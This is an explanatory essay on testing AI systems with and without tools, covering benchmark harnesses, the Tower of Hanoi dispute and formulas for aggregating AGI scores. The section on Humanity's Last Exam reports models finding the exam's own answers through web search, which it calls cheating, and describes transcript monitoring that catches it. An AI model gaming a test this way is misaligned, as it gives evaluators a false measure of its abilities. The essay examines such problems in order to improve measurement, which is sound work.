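Critics have replied that Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga doesn't have to look at her memory. This distinction is reasonable for people but works less well for language models. A model takes in its own notes, its chain of thought and search results in the same way, as text in its input. If everything the model has to read counts as external, then its chain of thought is external too, and only its weights count as internal.

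The boundary can also shift over time. In Philosophy Now's story, Otto's notebook fills up and his nephew gives him a laptop with a program that searches his notes. The program does a little of the remembering for him. A better program might answer questions Otto had never written about, and by then it would be hard to call the answers his beliefs.

None of this settles how to test an AI. Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, his doctor would still want to know how much he remembers without it.

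### Why test without tools

A tool-free test is useful for measuring one ability at a time. If a model solves a physics problem with a search engine and a code interpreter, the score alone doesn't show whether it worked out the physics, found the solution online or tried values until one fitted. Looking up answers is a particular problem with published benchmarks, because both the questions and the answers may be on the web. Search results also change, so a test with live search isn't quite the same test a year later.

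Another reason to test AI without tools is fairness. Burnell and colleagues note that people who test humans usually restrict external tools to keep control of the conditions. Applying the same restriction to an AI is the simplest way to treat humans and AI alike, even if the text an AI has memorized means that the restriction affects them differently.

Tools also fail. Morris and colleagues say one reason to keep cars with no automation is that a self-driving car's sensors may be unreliable in extreme weather. A hospital that uses an AI system has a similar reason to find out what the system can do when the network is down.

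Some statistical evidence suggests that tools change what a benchmark measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed the scores of 39 language models the way psychologists analyse intelligence test scores. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, and models show the same pattern across benchmarks. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single general factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Among those released from September 2024 onwards, it explained only 64%. Krakauer links this drop to models outsourcing their reasoning to tools. If that is the cause, a good score achieved with tools is a weaker sign that the model will do well on other tests. But the later figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm the drop. Reasoning models also arrived at the same time and could have caused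 it even without tools.

### "Capability contortions" and the memory tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and they test for it with ten groups of abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. They worry that tools can produce what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses something it is good at to compensate for something it is bad at, and so looks more general than it is.

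In one of their examples, a current model that can't store new memories relies instead on its large context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. It can reread an entire codebase whenever it needs information from the code. This is slow and expensive, a very long input can overload the model's attention, and the method breaks down on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Their other example is search. Developers often connect a model to a search tool because the model makes up facts when it answers from memory. The tool hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training, as well as its lack of any lasting memory of its own past work and conversations.

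The battery's rules on tools vary by test. The instructions are to turn tools off for common sense, arithmetic, short-term memory for text, made-up facts and all long-term memory storage, and to turn search on for current affairs. Other tests, such as algebra, have no rule about tools.

That last exception is hard to justify by the paper's own reasoning. A well-educated adult knows who the president is because they heard the news and remembered it. A model whose training ended a year ago can't do this, so it needs to search. Using search to make up for a missing memory is one of the contortions that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

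The strictest rule applies to long-term memory storage. The tester gives the AI information in one session and asks about it in a new one, with external tools such as internet search turned off. If the session stayed the same, the earlier text might still be in the context window, and the test would measure short-term memory instead. In one test, the AI reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user mentions their new weight and asks a week later for a calculation that depends on it.

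GPT-5 scored zero on all of the storage tests, as GPT-4 had. Conversations don't change a model's weights after training, and each new session starts with an empty context window, so the model can't remember anything from earlier sessions unless outside software saves the information and loads it again. If the tester treats saved notes as an external tool, the model is certain to score zero. The zero still reflects a real limitation, since a colleague who forgot everything overnight would be very hard to work with. But it doesn't show how well a complete system, with its notes, copes with that limitation.

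Some of the memory tests would also be difficult for a well-educated adult. In one, the AI sees a set of 10 to 20 words and must recall them 48 hours later, missing or inventing no more than about one word in ten. Most people who saw the list once would probably fail. The paper illustrates the same ability with a user who asks the AI for a reminder of the grocery list, which people write down because they know they will forget it.

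### Tools at work and on the road

Few experts work without tools outside an exam. A structural engineer would be reckless to design a bridge without software or a table of steel strengths. If she took a test without them, her score would fall, and a system could match that score without being good enough to help with the bridge. Testing a model without tools is in some ways like forbidding a literate person to write. Writing was once a new tool too, and few people now would judge an author's ability by what she can compose in her head.

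AI systems in everyday use have tools as well. Burnell and colleagues argue that results for a model alone will become less and less informative, because they don't show how the system performs with its other components. They add that the human brain also consists of connected modules with different functions, so being made of parts is no reason to treat an AI differently. People are tested with all of those modules, including the part of the brain that handles language.

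Morris and colleagues leave open whether a benchmark should let people use tools, possibly including AI-powered ones. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task and on how closely the test should resemble real life. Their example is the safety of self-driving cars. Comparing such a car with a driver who has no modern safety technology wouldn't be very informative, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some.

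In an invented example, unassisted drivers have 4 crashes per million kilometres, drivers with modern assistance have 2, and a self-driving car has 3. The car would pass a test modelled on the Level 2 sentence because it is safer than an unassisted human. But replacing assisted drivers with it would increase their crashes by half. A regulator should therefore compare the car with assisted drivers, while a researcher who wants to know whether machines have caught up with human reflexes might reasonably prefer to compare it with unassisted ones.

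If people can use the AI being tested, they can always submit its answer as their own, so the AI can do better than them only if they overrule it when it is right. AppSci-Bench came close to this arrangement, since its human participants worked with the same model that powered the agent they were competing against. Such a test is useful for finding out whether people still add anything, but it is a poor measure of whether a system has reached human level, because the human score rises every time the AI improves.

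### Which aids belong to the system

Soon after Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition, one critic was willing to call search a contortion but asked why a chain of thought isn't one. A model that writes out its steps uses its skill with text to compensate for weak logic, which fits the description of a contortion well. GPT-5 was tested in its automatic mode, so it probably reasoned this way on some questions. The critic also argued that expense can't be what makes something a contortion, because training a model is itself an extremely expensive workaround.

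The critic also objected to turning off any part of an AI. A novel by Vernor Vinge describes creatures that are each only about as clever as a wolf, but four or five of them can exchange thoughts by sound and form a single person. An examiner who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that their planet had no people. Similarly, an AI made of several simple parts might think as well as a human when the parts work together, but fail a test that separates them. A perfect score could therefore be good evidence of AGI even if a low score isn't good evidence against it. The critic accepted, however, that testing today's systems without tools probably has some use.

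The paper contains partial answers to these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might take the form of a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience, so they don't object to separate parts. Their speed tests count a model's thinking time, so a long chain of thought lowers its score. They also have a reason to care how a system arrives at its answers, because they set out to describe human-level cognition, not economic usefulness. But they give no general rule for deciding which aids belong to the system. A module that changes the weights could pass the memory tests, but a file of notes could not, and neither could Otto with his notebook, even if the answers were the same.

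The extended-mind argument suggests a possible rule, which is to count as part of the system whatever it always has available and relies on. A chain of thought would qualify, as would notes the system wrote and loads in every session, but a database the tester connected for the day would not. Built-in web search is borderline because the system always has it, but most of what it finds is other people's work. A tester who can't decide such a case can run the system with and without the component and publish both scores, along with a list of what the people being compared were allowed to use.

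## How much tools change the scores

Developers sometimes test a model on the same questions with and without tools and publish both scores. The gap depends heavily on the task. In research mathematics, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, got one more correct answer in 196 attempts with tools than without. On a set of puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by more than a third of the available points when a different harness let it keep its earlier reasoning.

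### An exam, a web search and research mathematics

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, some of them with images. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick web search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives percentage scores for three models with and without tools.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
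|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |

The tools for Opus 5 were web search, a way to open web pages, and code execution. Tools raised Opus 4.8's score by 8.1 points, which is more than the 6.5-point gap between Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, when neither used tools. Comparing Opus 4.8 with tools to Opus 5 without them would therefore make the older model look better. Tools also reverse the order of Opus 5 and Fable 5, but each score has a sampling error of about one point, so neither lead means much.

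A model with a search engine might find the exam's own answers. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam, has another model read every transcript for signs that an answer came from such a source, and counts confirmed cases as wrong. For the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check found three more instances of cheating. It would take about 210 undetected instances to explain Opus 5's whole gain from tools. That seems unlikely, although the checks could miss kinds of cheating they weren't designed to detect.

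DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports a much larger gain. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists its V4-Pro-0813 model at 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. A model with less stored knowledge may gain more from looking things up. But DeepSeek's documentation doesn't describe the tools, and the listing doesn't specify whether the test included the questions with images, so these scores shouldn't be ranked against Anthropic's. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI gives only a score with tools (57.2%), so readers can't tell how much the tools contributed. The same table lists Opus 5 at 63.6%, about a point below Anthropic's own figure.

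ArXivMath is a benchmark of questions drawn from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, each with a definite final answer. Anthropic used the 49 problems from June 2026, which are too new to have been in Opus 5's training data, and ran each one four times. The model scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, or 178 correct attempts against 179. Only 18 attempts had failed without tools, so there wasn't much room to improve, but tools still made almost no difference.

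Opus 5 also took the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or a harness and scored all 42 points, when the cutoff for a gold medal was 29. This is a rare comparison in which neither side has tools, since the students work with pen and paper. The conditions still weren't identical. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, though human experts graded only the first, and one solution had to be generated again with less thinking because the model had reached its length limit.

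Help from other agents seems to improve speed more than accuracy. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, a team of ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, about 3 points more than the best single agent. The team worked almost six times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for the model of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, on the same semi-private games. The harnesses differ in what the model can remember, and neither gives it a search engine or a code interpreter.

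The effect is easiest to see in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes its testing on the official harness in July. The model reasons privately before each action, but the harness discarded that reasoning as soon as the action was over. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

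OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a conversation that has grown too long. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Its score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter uses the same two features. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before acting.

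| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter adds between 36 points (at maximum effort) and 80 points (at low effort). Extra thinking generally helps a lot on the Standard harness, presumably because the model has to redo so much of its thinking, but it hardly matters on the Provider Adapter. Oddly, no reasoning beats low reasoning on the Standard harness, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the Standard harness's 62.7% run cost $26,098.

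ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. A harness built around one company's features measures how well the model does when it can use the memory its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

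OpenAI used the higher score to claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its results table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI says that it ran Astra on its own harness and that the two changed settings better match real use. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site TNW objected to the comparison because Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a warning.

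On the Standard harness, Astra improves on Sol by 55 points instead of 92. That is still a large gain between scores published less than two months apart, and OpenAI could have reported it without a footnote. Astra does saturate the benchmark with the Provider Adapter, but that is weak evidence of how far it is ahead of other companies' models.

The Provider Adapter is arguably the better choice for comparing Astra with people. The roughly 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Standard harness removes most of that memory from the model, and a person without it would play badly too. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among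 people who finished it, so it reflects somewhat better play than the typical tester's performance.

Astra has also played the games with a code interpreter, in a separate harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and predicting the guards' movements. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no comparable tools.

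### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute about testing models without tools began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple. The study tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see exactly where a solution went wrong.

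Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models were ahead on medium ones. Both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. Reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

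Their clearest example is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to another peg. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. The number of moves is therefore

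M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A program that follows this recipe takes only a few lines, and the same lines work for any number of discs. Without a program, the model has to write out every move correctly. If each move has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless solution is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves.

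| Discs | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

A model could therefore understand the puzzle perfectly and still fail the larger versions because it occasionally slips. Most people who know the method would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

Lawsen (2025) used a similar calculation to argue that the experiments had measured typing more than reasoning. His reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, notes that listing a move takes about 10 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or perhaps 13 discs, so larger puzzles could not be answered in full. He also cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the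 answer from getting too long.

The length limit can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine discs, well within the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that beyond about eight discs the models broke rules and returned to earlier positions, so not all the failed solutions were abbreviations. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs and pointed out that the first mistake usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight discs.

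A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the results either. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it should have solved only 73% of five-disc puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. With 12 discs it went wrong before move 50. The model therefore made more mistakes per move on larger puzzles, even before the length of the move list could have mattered much.

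Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Models normally choose each token partly by chance, and turning this off didn't prevent the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disc puzzles, down from 18%. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model that always picks the most likely token can still pick a wrong move.

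Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was more damaging: the study had marked models as failing versions that have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable versions, but replied that models already collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. Neither the length of the answer nor an accumulation of rare slips can explain that, so the three-pair result is better evidence of a reasoning problem than the Tower of Hanoi result. The researchers suggest that models may have seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

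### Writing a program instead

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable figures. A computer running such a program lists all 32,767 moves in an instant.

This shows that the models knew the algorithm, which isn't surprising because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. It doesn't show that they could have devised one for an unfamiliar puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues had left out tools for this reason and compared their test to an exam where students have to integrate by hand. But their own results suggest that a tool would help a great deal. When they put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, the collapse still came at about the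 same puzzle size. The models therefore had trouble at least partly with carrying out known steps exactly, which a computer program can do reliably.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a stricter version of this experiment. The ten discs had labels in random order, so a memorized solution was useless, and the model got an explicit rule for every move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disc to move. Move 12 is 1100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed when the model had to list many moves, and a failure to find the method can't explain that result.

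Newer models can handle larger puzzles, but studies up to April 2026 still found a limit. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles tested on its own and 91% with a system that expresses the problem in a formal planning language. The paper presents these results as evidence against earlier claims that language models can't manage more than six discs. With or without the system, the model still failed on problems where many constraints had to hold at once.

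*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as large as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, and still found that performance collapsed sharply once a puzzle needed more steps than the model could keep track of. These models all predate GPT-6 Astra, whose near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 runs suggest that it can keep track of a long series of moves when the harness preserves its reasoning. Those runs didn't test whether Astra can list a thousand moves without a mistake, so they don't show how many Tower of Hanoi discs it could manage.

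Tools can also improve a model's answers without improving its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without tools such as a code interpreter. Tools raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the reasoning was often shallower, and it became less coherent as the model used the tool more.

Some of the gain may not come from what the tool returns. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could use tools to inspect images while reasoning. The models often requested an image and then didn't use what it showed, or used it without a sensible plan. Most of the improvement came from the minority of cases in which the model called the tool for good reason and used the result. A score with tools therefore partly measures whether a model calls them when they are useful.

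### People with a search engine

The effect of tools on people's scores is harder to estimate because studies rarely test the same group with and without them. GPQA's non-experts had web access but scored only 9 percentage points above random guessing, so searching probably helped them little outside their own fields.

Specialists might gain more from the web than non-specialists, since they know what to look for and can recognize a good source, but they need time to use it. The teams in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition had internet access, but the time limit left them little chance to find and read a relevant paper. A model can search and run a program in seconds, so when time is short, the same tools probably help a model more than a person.

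### Which tasks depend on tools

The raw gain in points is misleading when a model already has a high score, because there is less left to gain. A fairer measure is the share of the missing points that the tool recovers:

share recovered = (score with − score without) ÷ (100 − score without)

| Task | System | Help it received | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Retained reasoning and compaction | 96% |
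| Tower of Hanoi | GPT-5-mini | A formal planning system | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 5 | Web search and code | 19% |
| ArXivMath | Claude Opus 5 | Tools | 6% |

The percentages come from different models with different kinds of help, so their order matters more than their exact values. Tools change the score most when a model has a workable method and needs to carry out many exact steps or remember what it has already learned. Search helps moderately on an exam whose questions are designed to be hard to answer by searching, and would help far more with ordinary questions about recent events. Tools hardly help when the hard part is finding the right idea.

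The choice of problems therefore largely determines how much the tool-free condition in the Level 2 sentence matters. On short questions that need insight, a model does nearly as well without tools, so a claim that it matches a chemist or a mathematician should hold whether or not it has them. On long tasks with many steps, the same model can look incompetent or nearly perfect depending on its harness. Those tasks are closer to OpenAI's Level 3, whose definition doesn't mention tools.

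## Whether a level can be reached in one domain alone

Suppose a system solves mathematical problems as well as people with doctorates in mathematics, but is no better at biology than a good student. The Level 2 sentence doesn't specify whether this system has reached the level. Anyone who applies the definition needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns scores in several domains into one score or one level. If the system gets a separate level in each domain, it is at Level 2 in mathematics and below it in biology. If it has to pass in every domain, it isn't at Level 2. If it has to pass in most domains, or if the designer averages its scores, the result depends on its other subjects and on where the designer sets the threshold.

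### Separate levels: the OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds and hopes eventually to have what it calls "a PISA for AI". Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, are a first step, with nine scales of five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as the kind of retrieval Google Search does, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 on these scales.

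| Rating | Domains |
|---|---|
| Level 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| Level 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

The ratings above predate nearly all reasoning models. The experts considered the preview of o1 but thought it too brittle for Level 3 in problem solving. That rating is probably out of date, since Claude Opus 5 has since scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

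The same level on two scales doesn't mean the same distance from human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, some scales use average people as the standard and others use experts. The scales also address models' tendency to make things up at different levels. A solution is required only at Level 5 of the knowledge scale, while systems must critically evaluate their own knowledge at Level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that every rating is 2 or 3 partly because it built the scales with the steps AI had already taken at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top.

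Each of the nine ratings is for the best AI of any type, so together they don't describe any single system either. In creativity, systems such as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, are at Level 3, while the typical language model is at Level 2. In social interaction, GPT-4o is at Level 2 because it remembers conversations well, and Sony's robot dog AIBO is at the same level because it has a body and some basic perception. A system that combined the best of everything in the table would have been well ahead of anything that existed in 2024.

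Rating each domain separately still requires a rule for combining abilities, because each domain has parts of its own. To earn a level, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level. The OECD's chapter on methods instead describes a rated system as able to do everything up to its level. The language rating clearly follows the looser rule, since language models got Level 3 even though the experts thought they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along.

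The OECD's domains are also hard to apply to the Level 2 sentence because they are abilities, such as problem solving and knowledge, that both a mathematician and a biologist need. A system that could do only the mathematician's work would have no natural place on these scales. Scales for academic fields would suit the sentence better, since people earn a doctorate in one field. A company could then claim Level 2 in mathematics alone, which is more modest than claiming Level 2 in general and much easier to check.

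### Most domains

The general levels of Morris and colleagues depend on performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which could mean 51% or 95%. Leaving the share open has some merit, because the list of tasks will change and 80% of one list isn't equivalent to 80% of another. But until someone settles the share, two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about which level a system has reached.

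Fixing the share wouldn't be enough, because the count also depends on how one divides the tasks. For example, a system might match doctorate holders in mathematics, physics and chemistry but not in biology.

| How the designer divides the subjects | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Mathematics, natural science as a whole | 1 of 2 | 50% |
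| Mathematics, physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology, physiology, microbiology | 3 of 7 | 43% |

The system has the same abilities in all three rows, but it passes in most subjects only in the first row. A developer who knew the results could choose the first list, and a critic could choose the third.

The obvious remedy is to fix the list of domains before testing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, says the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does this. Their ten domains come from an existing psychological theory, so nobody can drop an inconvenient one after seeing a system's scores without openly revising the definition. The assessment adds that a system could cover all ten domains without being able to cope with unfamiliar conditions, which the definition doesn't require.

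### An average: the AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow ones such as remembering a short list at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills and touch, and made each of the ten remaining broad abilities worth up to 10 points. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points, and 100% counts as AGI.

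| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit and training don't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
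| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, not an automatic benchmark. Anyone can test a system against the descriptions by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to arrive at somewhat different scores.

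GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but 12 of those points are for images and sound, including two in working memory. GPT-4 as tested could not process either. A text-only system can't score more than 72%, however well it reasons, because it loses at least 28 points on tests that use images or sound, including some of the working-memory tests. The reasoning score, which rose from 0 to 7, is a better measure than the total of the kind of problem-solving that the Level 2 sentence describes.

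Because of its weights, the AGI score is a poor guide to a system that does mathematics at a mathematician's level but can't do biology. Mathematics is worth 10 points, while biology, physics and chemistry share 2 points within general knowledge. If the three sciences count equally, a system that knew no biology would lose less than one point. The domain scores are also capped at the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, and a system that proved new theorems would get the same 10.

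Nobody seems to have updated the scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its scores for a leading model from the same table. The 57% score therefore dates from 2025, and there is no comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

A rule that counted domains would be harder to apply to GPT-5 than an average score, because it also needs a pass mark. GPT-5 passes three domains if the pass mark is 9 points out of 10, five if it is 6, and eight if it is 4.

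### When strengths pay for gaps

When scores are averaged, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that an average can make a system look general when it has no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues had largely conceded this. They note that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose power is limited by its worst part, which fits poorly with a total that adds up the parts.

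Fourati's solution is to change the formula. For n domain scores x₁ to xₙ, the generalized mean is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

where p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p = 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) average. The formula can't be used at p = 0 because it would divide by zero, but for tiny values of p, x^p is close to 1 + p ln x. The result then approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so strength elsewhere can't help. When p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean. This averages the reciprocals, 1/x, and then takes the reciprocal of the result, so a very low score counts heavily because its reciprocal is very large. As p falls further, M_p approaches the lowest score.

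In an invented example, a system scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth.

| Scores | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p near 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The weak domain rises to 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| The other nine rise to 1.0 instead | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 in every domain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

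The harmonic mean falls to 0.50 because the reciprocals of the nine strong scores add up to 10, and the reciprocal of the weak one is also 10. A small improvement in the weak domain raises this mean more than perfecting all the others would, but it barely changes the arithmetic mean. The choice of p can also change which system ranks higher. The uneven system scores higher than the one with 0.7 everywhere on the arithmetic mean, slightly higher on the geometric mean, and lower on the other two measures.

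Fourati applied the formula to a version of the ten domain scores in which GPT-5 averaged 58% instead of 57%. To avoid choosing one value of p, he also averaged the results over all values from −1 to 1.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean (p = 0) should be zero, not 16%. Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The result depends almost entirely on that floor. With the scores in the table of ten domains, a floor of 1% gives 39%, one millionth gives 15%, and one billionth gives 8%. One millionth is far too small to be the test's detection limit, since the table reports whole points and the smallest score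 above zero in any domain is 10% of that domain's total. The direction of the result is sound, but the 16% doesn't measure anything about GPT-5, and the same problem partly affects the 24%.

Fourati offers some outside support for the 24%, which is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another). But the 24% and the puzzle scores have no common unit, and agreement on one kind of puzzle could easily be a coincidence. Google's Gemini Deep Think has since scored 85% on those puzzles, but that score alone doesn't show that it has acquired a long-term memory.

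The stricter means also depend on how one groups the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model* sorts eight of the ten domains into two groups, learned knowledge and flexible thinking, and leaves out sight and hearing. If each domain counts equally within its group, GPT-5 gets 66% for knowledge and 47% for flexible thinking, and the geometric mean of the two is 55%. This result hides GPT-5's missing memory, because memory is averaged with the strong scores in the knowledge group before the geometric mean is taken.

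Splitting the domains has the opposite effect. When Fourati took the geometric mean of the scores for the parts of each domain, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60% to nearly zero because it got no points for phonetics, rhythm or musical judgment. He takes this as a sign that the original domain scores were inflated. But the same calculation would give a near-zero hearing score to a person who understands every word of a conversation and can't keep a beat.

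### Every domain

The strictest rule requires a system to reach the level in every domain. The OECD suggests Level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Two of those scales cover robotics and manipulating objects, so a program without a body could not qualify.

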